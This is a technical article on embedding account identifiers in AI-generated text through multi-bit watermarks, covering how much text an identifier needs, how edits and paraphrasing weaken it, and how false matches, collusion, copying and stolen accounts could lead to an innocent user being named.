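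A decoder can first run a zero-bit test on the same votes, but the test has to account for the decoder picking the winner at each position after counting the votes. Yoo and colleagues add up the winning votes at all positions and compare the sum with the total expected by chance for a single list fixed in advance. The winning side always has at least half the votes, so the sum is too high even in unmarked text. With 16 one-bit positions and 200 tokens, unmarked text would average a z-score of about 3.2 instead of 0. This probably explains why Gloaguen and colleagues found more false positives than the formula predicts when they ran the test on 1,000 passages of human writing. They corrected the problem by simulating unmarked text to measure how high the sum goes by chance.

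Another remedy is to reserve part of the payload for a checksum, which the software calculates from the remaining bits. A random string passes a checksum of k bits about once in 2ᵏ times. If 16 of 32 bits go to the checksum, only about one unmarked text in 65,536 will pass, but the account number has to fit into the other 16 bits.

Gloaguen and colleagues prefer to give each bit its own confidence score. In unmarked text, the votes on a bit behave like coin tosses. If a 300-token text gives 175 votes for 1 and 125 for 0, the decoder can accept the 1 with some confidence, because coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.5% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 165 to 135 would occur about 9% of the time, so the decoder should treat a bit with that split as unknown. The researchers' new measure, bit accuracy at a 1% false positive rate, counts a bit only if the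 decoder reads it correctly and chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

In the tests with perplexity at 4 or below, their simpler encoder reached 88.0% on this measure, compared with 59.6% for Yoo and colleagues' method. The version with the running tally recovers more numbers in full but scores lower on this measure, because it stops strengthening each bit once that bit is safely ahead, and few bits then stand out clearly from chance. A provider would have to choose between recovering more numbers in full and having better evidence for each bit.

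Confidence scores make a partial reading useful. If a decoder reads 20 bits of a 28-bit number with high confidence, only 256 of the 268 million possible numbers remain, and an investigator could compare those accounts with other evidence. However, the 1% limit applies to each bit separately, so a 32-bit decoder would report at least one bit with high confidence in more than a quarter of unmarked texts. The provider would still need to test the whole text before treating any of the bits as real.

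### Edited text

Editing reduces exact recovery much faster than it reduces the share of correct bits. Gloaguen and colleagues tested seven methods with 32-bit payloads, at settings that disturbed the text very little. After synonyms replaced 10% of the words, the best method, their own, read 70.7% of the bits correctly. That fell to 64.2% with 20% of the words replaced and 54.3% with half replaced, where chance would give 50%. Exact recovery was practically zero for every method even with 10% replaced.

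Stronger marks survive editing better. When the marks were allowed to raise perplexity to as much as 12, almost four times that of unmarked text, 89.8% of the bits from the simpler encoder were still readable after 20% of the words had changed. Even then, no method recovered more than 6.8% of the numbers in full.

Results look better with shorter payloads and strong marks. Janas and colleagues embedded 20 bits in 200 tokens and changed 10% of the tokens. Inserting random words was the hardest case for their method, and they recovered nearly 60% of the numbers exactly in that case. Qu and colleagues prove that their method tolerates an average of 17 insertions, deletions or substitutions in a 200-token text with a 20-bit payload.

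Qu and colleagues also mixed marked text with other writing, and their method recovered 90% of the numbers, compared with 32% for Yoo and colleagues' method. But when Jiang and colleagues replaced 20% of a 400-token text with unmarked writing, Qu and colleagues' method read only 61% of 36 bits correctly, down from 100%, while Jiang and colleagues' method read 97%. The two experiments used different payloads and lengths, and researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, so the true figure for Qu and colleagues' method may lie between these results.

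Paraphrasing damages the identifier most. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, no method read more than about 52% of the bits correctly after GPT-5 mini rewrote the texts, even with the strongest marks. Jiang and colleagues used a different paraphrasing model on 400-token texts with 36 bits, and the methods they compared read between 51% and 62% of the bits correctly.

The 90.01% that Zhu and colleagues report is therefore an outlier. Their light setting for the paraphraser DIPPER partly explains the high figure, but the same setting cut two rival methods to about 53% or less, so their method seems to preserve more of the payload. Gloaguen and colleagues did not include Zhu's method in their comparison. A test with heavier paraphrasing would show whether the advantage holds.

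A more radical approach puts the payload into whole sentences. *Robust Multi-Bit Text Watermark with LLM-Based Paraphrasers* (Xu, 2025) describes two paraphrasing models, one for 0 and one for 1, that rewrite a finished text sentence by sentence, alternating according to the bits of the payload. A trained classifier then reads one bit from each sentence. The mark reportedly survives both word substitution and sentence paraphrasing, but a 28-bit account number would require at least 28 sentences, and the provider would have to rewrite every answer before sending it.

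A watermark can remain detectable after the number it carries can no longer be read reliably. In Jiang and colleagues' paraphrasing test, one version of their method recognised 57.8% of the rewritten texts as watermarked, at a false positive rate of 1%, but read only 54.3% of the bits correctly. The provider could conclude that its model had probably produced such a text, but the account number it recovered would be little better than a guess.

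## How much text an account identifier needs

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Giving each of them a different number takes 31 bits, since 30 bits distinguish only 1.07 billion. The length of text needed to hold those 31 bits depends on how much information about the number each token carries, which in ordinary prose is a small fraction of a bit.

### The 31-bit calculation

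Suppose that each token answers one yes-or-no question about the account number, and that the answer is right 70% of the time. (When the model chose between two equally likely words in the earlier green-list example, 69% of the tokens were green.) Information theory sets a limit, called the capacity, on how many payload bits per token anyone can reliably read back from such answers:

C = 1 − H(0.7)

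H(0.7) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, about 0.88 bits. A perfectly reliable answer would carry one bit, but the decoder must also identify which answers are wrong, which uses about 0.88 bits per answer. That leaves about 0.12 bits per token for the payload, so 31 bits need at least 260 tokens, or roughly 195 words.

The 70% figure is only an illustration. The capacity is an upper bound that real codes approach only in very long texts. The table shows how the length changes with the accuracy of the answers. The last column uses a standard approximation for the best possible code of limited length.

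| Right answers | Most bits per token | Fewest tokens for 31 bits | Tokens for 99% exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.029 | 1,070 | 1,870 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 260 | 460 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 110 | 190 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 60 | 90 |

The number of accounts affects the minimum text length much less than the accuracy does. Identifying each of Anthropic's 300,000 business customers would take 19 bits. OpenAI has 4,000 times as many users, but at 70% accuracy its minimum is only 260 tokens, compared with 160 for Anthropic.

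Some published schemes do better than the 70% row. Qu and colleagues usually recovered 32 bits from 200 tokens, an average of at least about 0.16 bits per token. They used a strong watermark and a model that often had many plausible next tokens.

### Why short texts do worse

A 260-token text has an average of 78 wrong answers, with a standard deviation of about 7. Even the best code fails when there are more than about 81 wrong answers, because some other account's number is then likely to fit the text just as well. About a third of 260-token texts exceed that limit. With 460 tokens, the best code succeeds 99% of the time.

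Simple codes need far more text. If the decoder takes a majority vote on each bit, as in the method of Yoo and colleagues, 460 tokens provide about 15 votes per bit. If each vote is correct 70% of the time, the decoder would recover all 31 bits only about 20% of the time. It would need roughly 2,000 tokens to raise that to 99%.

A 60-token post carries at most about 7 bits, enough to narrow the author down to about 9 million of the 1.2 billion accounts. Chance matters even more at this length, so a list of the 9 million accounts that best match the post would include the right one about three-quarters of the time. To be 99% sure of including it, the provider would need to list about 220 million accounts.

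### Pooling several messages

Five such posts from one account contain 300 tokens and carry up to 36 bits, enough in principle to identify the account. The best code would succeed about 80% of the time, provided that each post carries new information about the account number. In the method of Gloaguen and colleagues, the information encoded depends on the preceding words, so it differs between posts. In the codebook method of Janas and colleagues, every text starts at the first bit of the codeword, so the five posts would give five readings of the same 60 bits. Repeated readings help to correct errors but add less information than new ones, and the five posts would carry at most 27 bits.

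The investigator must also know that the posts share an account. If five posts out of 20 belong together and nobody knows which, there are 15,504 possible groups to test, and a wrong identifier could match any of them by chance. Offsetting this added risk of a false match takes about 14 more bits, or roughly two more posts.

The romance scam avoids this problem, because the victim knows that all the messages came from the same correspondent. Fifty 40-token messages contain 2,000 tokens, which is enough even at 60% accuracy. A bot could defeat the pooling by switching between accounts during the correspondence.

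### More than two classes of token

Dividing the vocabulary into two lists leaves some of the model's word choices unable to carry the identifier. If the next word can only be "overcast" or "grey", with equal probability, both land on the wrong list a quarter of the time, and then no bonus is large enough to help. The bit read from that word is therefore right at most 75% of the time, which limits each token to 0.19 bits.

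With four classes instead of two, the two words share a class a quarter of the time rather than half. The account number can set an order of preference among the classes, and the software picks the word whose class ranks higher. This raises the limit from 0.19 bits per token to 0.25, and eight classes raise it to 0.27.

*ARCMARK* (Gilani, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives every token in the vocabulary its own place on a circle, using the key and the last three tokens to set the arrangement. The scheme converts the account number into a point on the circle, which changes at each step, and favours tokens close to that point. An optimisation step keeps each token's average probability the same as it would be without the watermark. To decode a text, the software calculates where the points would have been for each possible account number, adds up their distances from the tokens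 in the text, and returns the number with the smallest total.

Gilani and colleagues also derive the capacity of any watermark that leaves the average word probabilities unchanged. This capacity is the most that a token can reveal about the message under any permitted rule for choosing tokens. In a simple case, where the model always has an even choice between two words drawn at random from a very large vocabulary, the capacity is about 0.279 bits per token, and they prove that ArcMark reaches it. At that rate, 31 bits need at least 111 tokens, compared with 164 for two lists.

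A choice between two equally likely words has one bit of entropy, so even ArcMark loses nearly three-quarters of it. The decoder receives the chosen word but not the alternative. If it had both, each choice could carry a full bit.

The capacity rises quickly when the model has more options. If it chose among four equally likely words each time, the same calculation would give about 0.92 bits per token, so 34 tokens could encode an account number. Real models move between these extremes within a sentence. The theorem treats the choices at each position as independent, but a quotation or a standard legal clause can leave a model with no real choice for dozens of tokens in a row.

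Gilani and colleagues tested ArcMark on news-style texts from three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. From 300 tokens, it recovered complete payloads of up to 32 bits more reliably than BiMark, another scheme that leaves the average probabilities unchanged. The difference was larger for longer payloads. On Qwen3-8B, text with a 32-bit payload had a perplexity of 3.89, compared with 3.94 for unmarked text. After the researchers translated 30% of the sentences into French and back, ArcMark still recovered 24-bit payloads more often than BiMark did from unaltered texts.

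### Predictable text

Suppose the model has an even choice between two words at only 40% of the tokens, and no choice at the rest. The tokens with no choice are on the right list half the time by chance, so accuracy with two lists is at most 60%, compared with 75% when every token offers an even choice. The minimum for 31 bits rises from 164 tokens to about 1,070.

The fixed tokens add noise, so the text must be 6.5 times as long even though the share of free tokens has fallen only by a factor of 2.5. When the signal is weak, halving that share roughly quadruples the length needed. A decoder that could identify the free tokens could ignore the others and would need only about 410 tokens. Running a language model over the text, as PURA's decoder does, is one way to estimate which tokens are free.

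In a sample paragraph of 55 words, Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) marks eight that a similar word could replace. If these were the only free choices and the alternatives for each were equally likely, a 31-bit identifier would need about 8,000 words. Most prose would need fewer, because a model can also change the structure of a sentence or the point it makes next.

Low entropy is also Janas and colleagues' explanation for their weaker results on instruction-tuned models, the kind that chatbots use. An API customer can also remove the randomness in sampling by setting the temperature to zero. The model then always takes its most probable token, so a scheme that changes only the random draw cannot embed an identifier.

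A factual question may leave the model no choice of words. *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a user asking for Shakespeare's most famous saying. If every token in a 20-token answer were as predictable as "Mathematica" in the earlier example, the answer would have about 1.6 bits of entropy. A watermark that preserves the model's probabilities can't hide more than that in the answer, whatever code it uses.

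Program code is similar. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, cite coding as a task where low entropy makes watermarking particularly difficult. A programming language's rules fix most of the punctuation and keywords. A model has more freedom in comments and variable names, so a long program might hold an identifier that would not fit in a single function. But comments and names are also what a programmer can most easily change without breaking the program.

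Gilani and colleagues found that a 16-bit payload did not noticeably harm a model's performance on two coding tests. However, where a model has few choices, a watermark that preserves its probabilities will do little harm but also carry little information.

### OpenAI's tests of textGrain

OpenAI's tests of textGrain give a rough idea of how much room a commercial watermark leaves for an identifier. 机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026) explains the method with an example from OpenAI's technical report. After "The morning was", the model gives "warm" a probability of 30%, "cold" 25%, "mild" 15%, and "calm", "sunny" and "bright" 10% each. The method uses the key and the preceding words to sort these six words into three groups: "warm" and "calm" (40% in total), "cold" and "sunny" (35%), and "mild" and "bright" (25%).

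The key then determines new probabilities for the groups, in this case 4%, 69% and 27%. The software draws a group, then draws a word from it in proportion to the words' original probabilities. This raises the chance of "cold" from 25% to about 49%. Another key might lower it, and the average over all keys is still 25%.

Under Aaronson's scheme, the same key and preceding text always lead to the same next word, so a user who repeats a prompt gets the same answer. OpenAI's method keeps some of the randomness. A setting between 0 and 1, called the entropy budget, limits the average share of the model's entropy that the watermark can use. It would also limit an identifier embedded the same way. With a budget of one half, a token with one bit of entropy could carry at most half a bit of the account number, and probably much less, since the decoder doesn't have the model's probabilities.

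OpenAI's detection rate for psychology texts was about 80% for 200-token passages, at a target false positive rate of 1%, and about 95% for 400-token passages. Rijo reports that detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words.

*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊晓丽 [Fan Xiaoli], 2026) reports that the editing results come from a separate test on 400-token texts. The detector found the watermark in 92% of the unedited texts, in 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and in 17% after synonyms replaced 25%. The drop to 17% is therefore from 92%, not from the 80% for shorter passages.

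We can roughly convert these results into the accuracy figures in the table. To cross a 1% threshold 80% of the time, marked texts must score an average of about 3.2 standard deviations above unmarked text. A two-list watermark would reach that in 200 tokens if 61% of them were on the favoured list. The result for 400 tokens corresponds to about 60% of tokens being on that list.

An identifier of the same strength would therefore need at least 850 to 1,100 tokens of psychology prose, and nearly twice as many for 99% recovery. This conversion is crude because it assumes that every passage is equally easy to mark and that the watermark uses two lists, which textGrain doesn't. Still, it suggests that the 70% in the first calculation is too high for a watermark as gentle as OpenAI's.

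Replacing words weakened the signal, so an edited text would have to be longer to provide the same evidence. By the same conversion, it would have to be about 1.9 times as long with 10% of the words replaced and about 7.4 times as long with 25% replaced. At the 25% level, an identifier that fitted into 1,000 unedited tokens would need about 7,400.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) prove in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* that editing and low entropy together affect textGrain more than they affect Aaronson's scheme. They measure the model's uncertainty as one minus the probability of its most likely token. In long texts with a weak signal, halving the share of tokens that keep the watermark roughly quadruples the length needed under either scheme. Halving the uncertainty quadruples the length needed for textGrain but only doubles it for Aaronson's scheme.

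The cause is that textGrain's key selects from a limited number of alternative sets of group probabilities. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee construct a toy scheme that preserves as much randomness as textGrain and remains detectable in a case where textGrain does not. A provider might therefore be able to keep its answers varied while losing less of the signal.

Detectors are improving too. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports detection rates of 91 to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of OpenAI's target. Its detector weights each token according to its probability. A decoder that weighted tokens similarly might read an account number from a shorter text.

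These lengths may not apply to other languages. Li Xiang, first author of OpenAI's report, told Fan that textGrain's settings for English need adjusting for Chinese, which has a different vocabulary and statistical patterns. He expects the watermark to catch mainly people who paste AI text unchanged.

### What fits in a message, an email or an essay

The next table applies the capacity to four kinds of text, using the rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word. The 60% columns roughly match the strength of OpenAI's watermark, and the 70% columns match the first calculation. The bit counts are upper bounds for unedited text, and the numbers of accounts are the fewest that would remain as possible sources out of 1.2 billion.

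| Text | Tokens | Bits at 60% | Accounts left | Bits at 70% | Accounts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160-character text message | 40 | 1.2 | 540 million | 4.7 | 45 million |
| Short post | 60 | 1.7 | 360 million | 7.1 | 9 million |
| 150-word email | 200 | 5.8 | 21 million | 23.7 | 90 |
| 1,500-word essay | 2,000 | 58 | 1 | 237 | 1 |

A single text message or post is too short to identify an account in either case. Much of the abuse that people would like to trace therefore can't be traced this way. Janas and colleagues cite estimates that 16 to 33% of online reviews are inauthentic, and note that reviews, comments and social media posts are routinely well below 200 tokens. The EU's duty to mark AI text also exempts "very short text", according to the Australian Computer Society.

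The email is the borderline case. At 70%, the provider might narrow the sender down to about 90 accounts and check them against other evidence, such as the time and the subject. At 60%, the same email would leave 21 million accounts. A phishing email could be even harder to trace, because it usually contains standard phrases and the sender may change the names and links.

An unedited essay is long enough to hold an account identifier at either accuracy, and the nurse's complaint would be too if it ran to several pages. Making the identifier robust enough to survive editing uses much of the spare length. *Is Text Watermarking a lost cause?*, a forum post about the smallest text that could hold a watermark, concludes that making a mark robust greatly reduces its efficiency. Replacing a quarter of the essay's words with synonyms would reduce the 58 bits in the 60% column to about 8.

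### Shorter payloads

A provider could embed less than a full account number. Eight bits could assign each customer to one of 256 groups, or record the week in which the model wrote the text, over a span of 256 weeks (almost five years). At 70% accuracy, eight bits need at least 67 tokens, and about 190 to be recovered 99% of the time. At 60% accuracy, those figures rise to about 275 and 730. An eight-bit payload might therefore fit into a long email, but still not into a typical post.

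Embedding the week a text was written wouldn't identify anyone, but it would narrow the provider's search to that week's records. This would help most with edited text, where a search through years of answers is more likely to turn up a false match. Eight bits would also be enough to give each employee of a 200-person company a unique number for tracing leaks.

With 1.2 billion users, each of the 256 groups would contain about 4.7 million people. That would protect the nurse from anyone who had only her complaint, but not from an employer who already had a shortlist. If the employer had six suspects with chatbot accounts, the same number as in the Reality Winner audit, they would probably all be in different groups, so eight bits would be enough to tell them apart.

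The protection also requires each customer to stay in the same group. If the provider assigned customers to new groups for every text, four texts from one account could together reveal 32 bits, enough to identify it. With permanent groups, a hundred texts would still reveal only the same eight bits.

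## How an innocent user could be named

A provider needs more text to avoid naming the wrong account than to find the right one. Each account it checks is another chance for the text to match an innocent user's identifier by coincidence.

### One key for every account

The risk is easiest to calculate when each account has its own key. The provider runs the green-list test with every key and names the account with the highest z. For a single key, a threshold of z = 2.33 gives a 1% false positive rate. With 1.2 billion keys, a human-written page would cross that threshold for about 12 million accounts. Even at z = 4, the threshold Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose for a single key, about 38,000 accounts would match.

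If each test has a false positive rate p and there are M accounts, the chance that an unmarked text matches at least one account is 1 − (1 − p)^M, or roughly M × p when p is tiny. To keep that chance to one in a million with 1.2 billion accounts, the provider must set p at about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, which corresponds to a z-score of about 8.

If 70% of a text's T tokens are green, z equals 0.4√T, which passes 2.33 at 34 tokens and reaches 8 at about 400. The table shows how the required length depends on the number of accounts tested, with the same one-in-a-million limit in every row.

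| Accounts tested | False positive rate allowed per test | z | Tokens at 70% green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.8 | 140 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.1 | 160 |
| 300,000 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹² | 6.9 | 295 |
| 1.2 billion | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8.0 | 400 |

If 70% is only the average share of green tokens, about half of all 400-token texts will fall short of the threshold. The provider would need about 640 tokens per text to catch 99% of texts.

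An investigator with six suspects could use the second row only if the list came from other evidence. If the decoder picked the six best-matching accounts out of 1.2 billion, the provider has in effect tested all 1.2 billion and must use the last row. The ranked candidate lists that Yoo and colleagues propose carry this risk.

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in tracing text to individual users. Besides false positives and misses, it counts false accusations, in which marked text is traced to the wrong user. A false positive on human-written text can also name an innocent user, and to that person the two errors are the same.

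The researchers simulated 1,000 users with 100 texts each, generated by Guanaco-7B, an instruction-tuned model. The texts were unedited and averaged 149 tokens. To imitate a larger service, the researchers added accounts that had produced no text. They set the threshold so that at most one unmarked text in a million would be traced to any user. With the green list, they identified the source of 69% of the texts among 10 users, 55% among 10,000, and about half among 100,000. They made no false accusations among the 100,000 users.

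The absence of false accusations is expected given the threshold. For an innocent account to be named, it would have to outscore the true one and reach a level that unmarked text reaches for any account only once in a million times. Adding users therefore increased misses but not false accusations. Each tenfold increase in users lowered the share of sources found by about five percentage points, so if the trend continued, the provider would find roughly 30% of sources among 1.2 billion accounts.

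### When the formula is wrong

A strict threshold does not protect innocent users if the formula behind it understates how often chance produces a high score. Fernandez and colleagues ran a million tests, checking each of 100,000 Wikipedia passages against ten keys. The usual z-test produced many more false positives than it should have. A short article about a genus of insects got a p-value of 10⁻²¹ because it repeated the same few tokens. That is far below 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, the threshold for 1.2 billion accounts, so the test would have attributed the article to a customer.

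The researchers replaced the normal approximation with an exact calculation and, like Kirchenbauer and colleagues, counted repeated phrases only once. The observed false positive rate then matched the predicted one in nearly every setting. But a million tests can only confirm a rate of about one in a million, so for a rate of one in a million billion, the provider would be relying on theory.

*Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule that does not depend on such an approximation, for watermarks that leave the model's probabilities unchanged. In the basic scheme, each user's key leads the model to exactly one text, so the chance that an innocent user's key produces the disputed text equals the chance that the unmarked model would write it. The decoder names a user only if that chance is below δ/N, where N is the number of users and δ is the accepted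 chance of naming anyone wrongly. With 1.2 billion users and δ at one in a million, the text must contain about 50 bits of entropy, or about 50 tokens at one bit each.

The decoder that achieves this efficiency needs the model's probabilities and compares the text with each user's key token by token, so editing can break the match. Li and colleagues leave open whether a scheme that survives editing could be as efficient. They also prove that there is always a range of lengths at which a provider can show that its model wrote a text but can't tell for whom. In the green-list example, if all accounts also shared a mark of the same strength, that range would run from 34 to 400 tokens. For a text in that range, the provider should report that its model probably wrote it, without naming a user.

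### Decoders that always return a number

Writing the account number into the text as a payload doesn't avoid the problem, because reading 31 bits means choosing the best match among 2.1 billion numbers. If 1.2 billion of those belong to customers, a random result matches a real customer's number 56% of the time. To bring that below one in a million, the provider would need a 51-bit payload, with most numbers unassigned. At 70% accuracy, the minimum text length would rise from 260 tokens to about 430.

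*Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (Fu and Russell, 2025) measured the false positive rate when a provider uses the best-matching identifier to decide whether a text is watermarked at all. The rate rose from 17.8% with 20 keys to 29.5% with 2,000. The increase is more informative than the rates themselves, which are high partly because the researchers tuned the thresholds on sample texts instead of fixing a low false positive rate in advance.

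One remedy is to use some tokens only for detection and the rest only for identification. The detection test then uses a single key, regardless of the number of users. In a test with 1,000 possible users, a version that also required a strong identifier score cut false positives from 23.1% to 9.2%. But the share of texts it classified entirely correctly, including the user, fell from 75.4% to 71.8% because fewer tokens carried the identifier.

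Error correction can increase false positives because it turns noise into a valid number. *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* reports tests on 200-token texts after synonyms had replaced 10% of the words. Yoo and colleagues' method flagged about half of the unmarked texts, and Qu and colleagues' method flagged more than 90%. In the 32-bit version described earlier, random segments would be close enough to a valid number to be corrected only about 2% of the time, so the higher rate suggests that the tested decoder returned a number even when correction had failed.

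The paper proposes an alternative called BREW, which divides the text into blocks of 31 tokens and writes a 31-bit codeword into each, one bit per token. The codeword carries a six-bit number and can be recovered despite up to seven errors. The key determines how the codeword changes from block to block. The detector accepts a block only if it matches the codeword expected at that position.

A random block has an 11% chance of being within seven errors of any of the 64 valid codewords, but only a 0.17% chance of being that close to a particular one. A 200-token text contains six blocks, so about half of all unmarked texts would produce at least one match if the detector accepted any valid codeword, compared with about 1% if it accepted only the expected one. In the test with synonyms, BREW detected 96.5% of marked texts with a false positive rate of 2%.

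However, a provider tracing a text doesn't know which number to expect. BREW first takes a vote among the blocks to choose the number, then checks each block against the winner. A single matching block proves little, because the winning number may have come from that block. Two blocks would agree by chance in about 0.3% of unmarked texts, before allowing for the shifted positions that the detector also tries. The default rule in the experiments requires only one match, so a provider using BREW to accuse people should require at least two.

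Six bits are also far too few to name an account, since they would divide 1.2 billion users into 64 groups of about 19 million. A follow-up, *CORE-BREW* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), improves recovery from edited text by accounting for how reliable each bit is. This can also make the decoder accept more unmarked texts, so the method requires a minimum score for each block.

### Texts by several users

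A decoder can also name an innocent customer when two others combine their texts. Suppose two colleagues with account numbers 3 and 5 merge their drafts of a report. In binary, the numbers are 0011 and 0101. Both drafts support a 0 in the first position and a 1 in the last, but they disagree about the two in the middle. Depending on which bit has more support in each middle position, the decoder may return 3 or 5, or it may return 1 (0001) or 7 (0111), whose owners had no part in the report.

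Fingerprinting codes prevent this. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024), a later version of the paper with the romance scam example, illustrates them with a film distributor who sends advance copies to reviewers. Each copy carries a different codeword, with one letter hidden in each of a series of scenes. If a reviewer leaks the film, the distributor reads the codeword and finds the source. If several reviewers splice scenes from their copies to hide the source, the code must still identify at least one of them without implicating a reviewer who kept the film private.

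It can do so because the group has only its own copies. Where all the colluders' codewords have the same bit, the leaked copy has it too, which Laarhoven (2019) calls the marking assumption in *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes*. In a scheme by the computer scientist Gábor Tardos, the distributor picks a secret probability for each position and gives each user a 1 there with that probability. The distributor later compares the leaked codeword with every user's and scores each position, with more weight for rare matches.

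Suppose the probability of a 1 at one position is 0.1 and the leaked copy has a 1 there. In a widely used version of the scoring rule, a user whose codeword also has a 1 gains 3 points, and a user with a 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent user has a 10% chance of gaining 3 and a 90% chance of losing a third, for an average of zero. The colluders gain points on average because the leaked bit came from one of them. Over enough positions, their scores rise above everyone else's, and the distributor accuses only users whose scores pass a threshold.

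The codewords have to be long. In an early design by Boneh and Shaw, their length grew with the fourth power of the number of colluders. Tardos reduced this to the square and proved that no code's length can grow more slowly. According to Laarhoven, the best later versions need about 2c² ln n bits for c colluders among n users. For 1.2 billion users, a plain account number takes 31 bits, while these codewords take about 170 bits for two colluders, 380 for three and 4,200 for ten. At 0.12 bits per token, the limit for 70% accuracy, reading them in full would take at least 1,400, 3,200 and 35,000 tokens respectively.

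Later work shortened Tardos's code partly by treating false accusations and missed colluders as separate errors. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, made the code about five times shorter than the original, partly by letting more colluders escape while keeping false accusations rare. A provider that cares most about protecting innocent users could make the same choice.

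Cohen and colleagues adapt these codes to text. Their scheme has two keys for each position in the codeword, one for 0 and one for 1. For each stretch of text with enough entropy, the software picks a position at random and applies a zero-bit watermark with the key for the customer's bit at that position. To read the codeword, the decoder tests both keys for every position and leaves a blank where neither matches.

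They prove that if at most c customers contributed, and the final text still resembles enough of those stretches, the decoder will name at least one contributor and nobody else, except with negligible probability. The number of stretches needed grows with the square of c, times a logarithmic factor. Each stretch must be long enough to pass a zero-bit test by itself. Even at 34 tokens per stretch, carrying all 380 bits for three contributors would take about 13,000 tokens, or nearly 10,000 words. Tolerating blanks requires a longer code.

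The guarantee is also limited to groups of at most c users, and the provider has to choose c in advance. It requires a zero-bit watermark that no efficient test can detect without the key, and the green list and Aaronson's scheme don't meet this standard. For weaker schemes like these, Cohen and colleagues can prove the result only if the disputed text contains essentially everything the model wrote for the group, though they expect the design to work better than that in practice.

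A "colluder" in this theorem is anyone whose output is in the text, including a colleague who contributed two harmless paragraphs to a document that someone else made defamatory. The guarantee still holds even if the decoder names that colleague and misses the person responsible.

### The right account and the wrong person

Someone may also deliberately frame an innocent user. *Pin It on Anyone* (2026) shows that, in several published multi-bit schemes, a person without the key can make a text carry another user's identifier. Forgery by people who have the key is a separate risk, and *SAEMark* (2025), a design for attributing text to users, claims no cryptographic protection against it. A provider that presents a match as evidence would therefore have to show who had access to its key.

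An innocent user could also be named without any forgery if someone stole their account, and no statistical threshold can reduce this risk. If one in a hundred accounts traced in scam cases were stolen, that rate would be 10,000 times the one-in-a-million chance of a coincidental match. Tightening the limit on coincidental matches to one in a billion would raise the text length needed from 400 tokens to about 480, but just as many theft victims would be wrongly named.

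Copying is a more ordinary cause than either. A trade union officer might use a chatbot to draft a template letter for members. Hundreds of them could send it to their employers, and every copy would contain the officer's identifier. If one member added a threat at the end, the decoder would still trace the letter to the officer. A volunteer who uses a chatbot to translate leaflets for a charity would leave their identifier in every leaflet, although other people chose what they say.

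Quotations can have the same effect. Suppose a 1,000-token anonymous letter quotes 400 tokens from a company's AI-written press release, and the sender wrote the rest by hand. If 70% of the quoted tokens and 50% of the others are green, the whole letter has a z of about 5, which is too low for the provider to name anyone. But if the provider searches the letter for its most strongly marked passage, it may find the quotation and name the company's press officer. Testing 600 overlapping passages also creates more opportunities for a chance match, so the threshold should rise from 8 to about 8.7. The higher threshold would prevent some chance matches, but the decoder could still correctly match the quotation to the press officer, who didn't send the letter.

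A mark can also survive edits that reverse the meaning of a text. In *Watermarked LLMs Offer Benefits, but Leading Strategies Come With Tradeoffs*, Qi Pang, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that a positive result means only that a large share of the tokens probably came from the model, not that the model wrote a whole sentence. A customer might ask for a polite complaint and someone else might add a sentence that makes it a threat, yet the mark could still identify the customer.

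*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) describes a partial remedy called Cocktail, which combines a robust mark with a fragile one. At each token, the fragile mark depends on all the preceding text, so an edit disturbs it from that point on. If the robust mark is present and the fragile one is broken, someone has probably changed the text since the model produced it. This would support the customer's account, but correcting a typo can also break the fragile mark.

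### What a match proves

At best, a match shows that the provider's model generated much of the text through a particular account. It doesn't show who typed the prompt, who sent the text or what they intended. Investigators need evidence independent of the watermark for each of these. A second text with the same identifier makes a coincidence less likely, but it does nothing to rule out a stolen account.

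The best corroboration would be the provider's record of the conversation, if it still has one. A stored answer that matches the text would rule out a chance match and most forgeries, and comparing the two would reveal any later changes. The prompt might also show whether the user wanted a threat or a template. If the provider has deleted the conversation, its connection logs may show whether the request came from the customer's usual device and location. Investigators could also look for a draft on the suspect's computer, a payment from the victim, or earlier contact between the two (email contact singled out Reality Winner).

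The one-in-a-million limit applies to the chance that an unmarked text would be traced to anyone. It is easily misread as the chance that the person named is innocent. As with searches of provider records, a match found while checking texts in bulk is much weaker evidence than a match in a letter that the police already had reason to suspect.

How much corroboration a match needs depends on what would happen to the user. Fu and Russell mention wrongful account suspension as one consequence of false positives. A provider can reverse a suspension within a day if the customer explains that someone stole their password. An arrest or a dismissal is much harder to undo, so a match should at most be a reason to look for more evidence before either.

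### Contesting a match when the key is secret

Someone accused of writing a text can check printer dots with a magnifying glass but can't repeat the test for a text watermark, because the provider can't publish the key without helping people to remove or forge its marks. The obvious compromise is to give the key and the decoder to an independent expert who is bound to keep them secret.

The expert should first find out how the provider arrived at the name. The important details are how many accounts and passages it tested, whether it set the threshold beforehand, how it treated repeated phrases, and how close the second-best account's score was. If the provider reports only the best-matching account, the defence is missing most of the information it needs.

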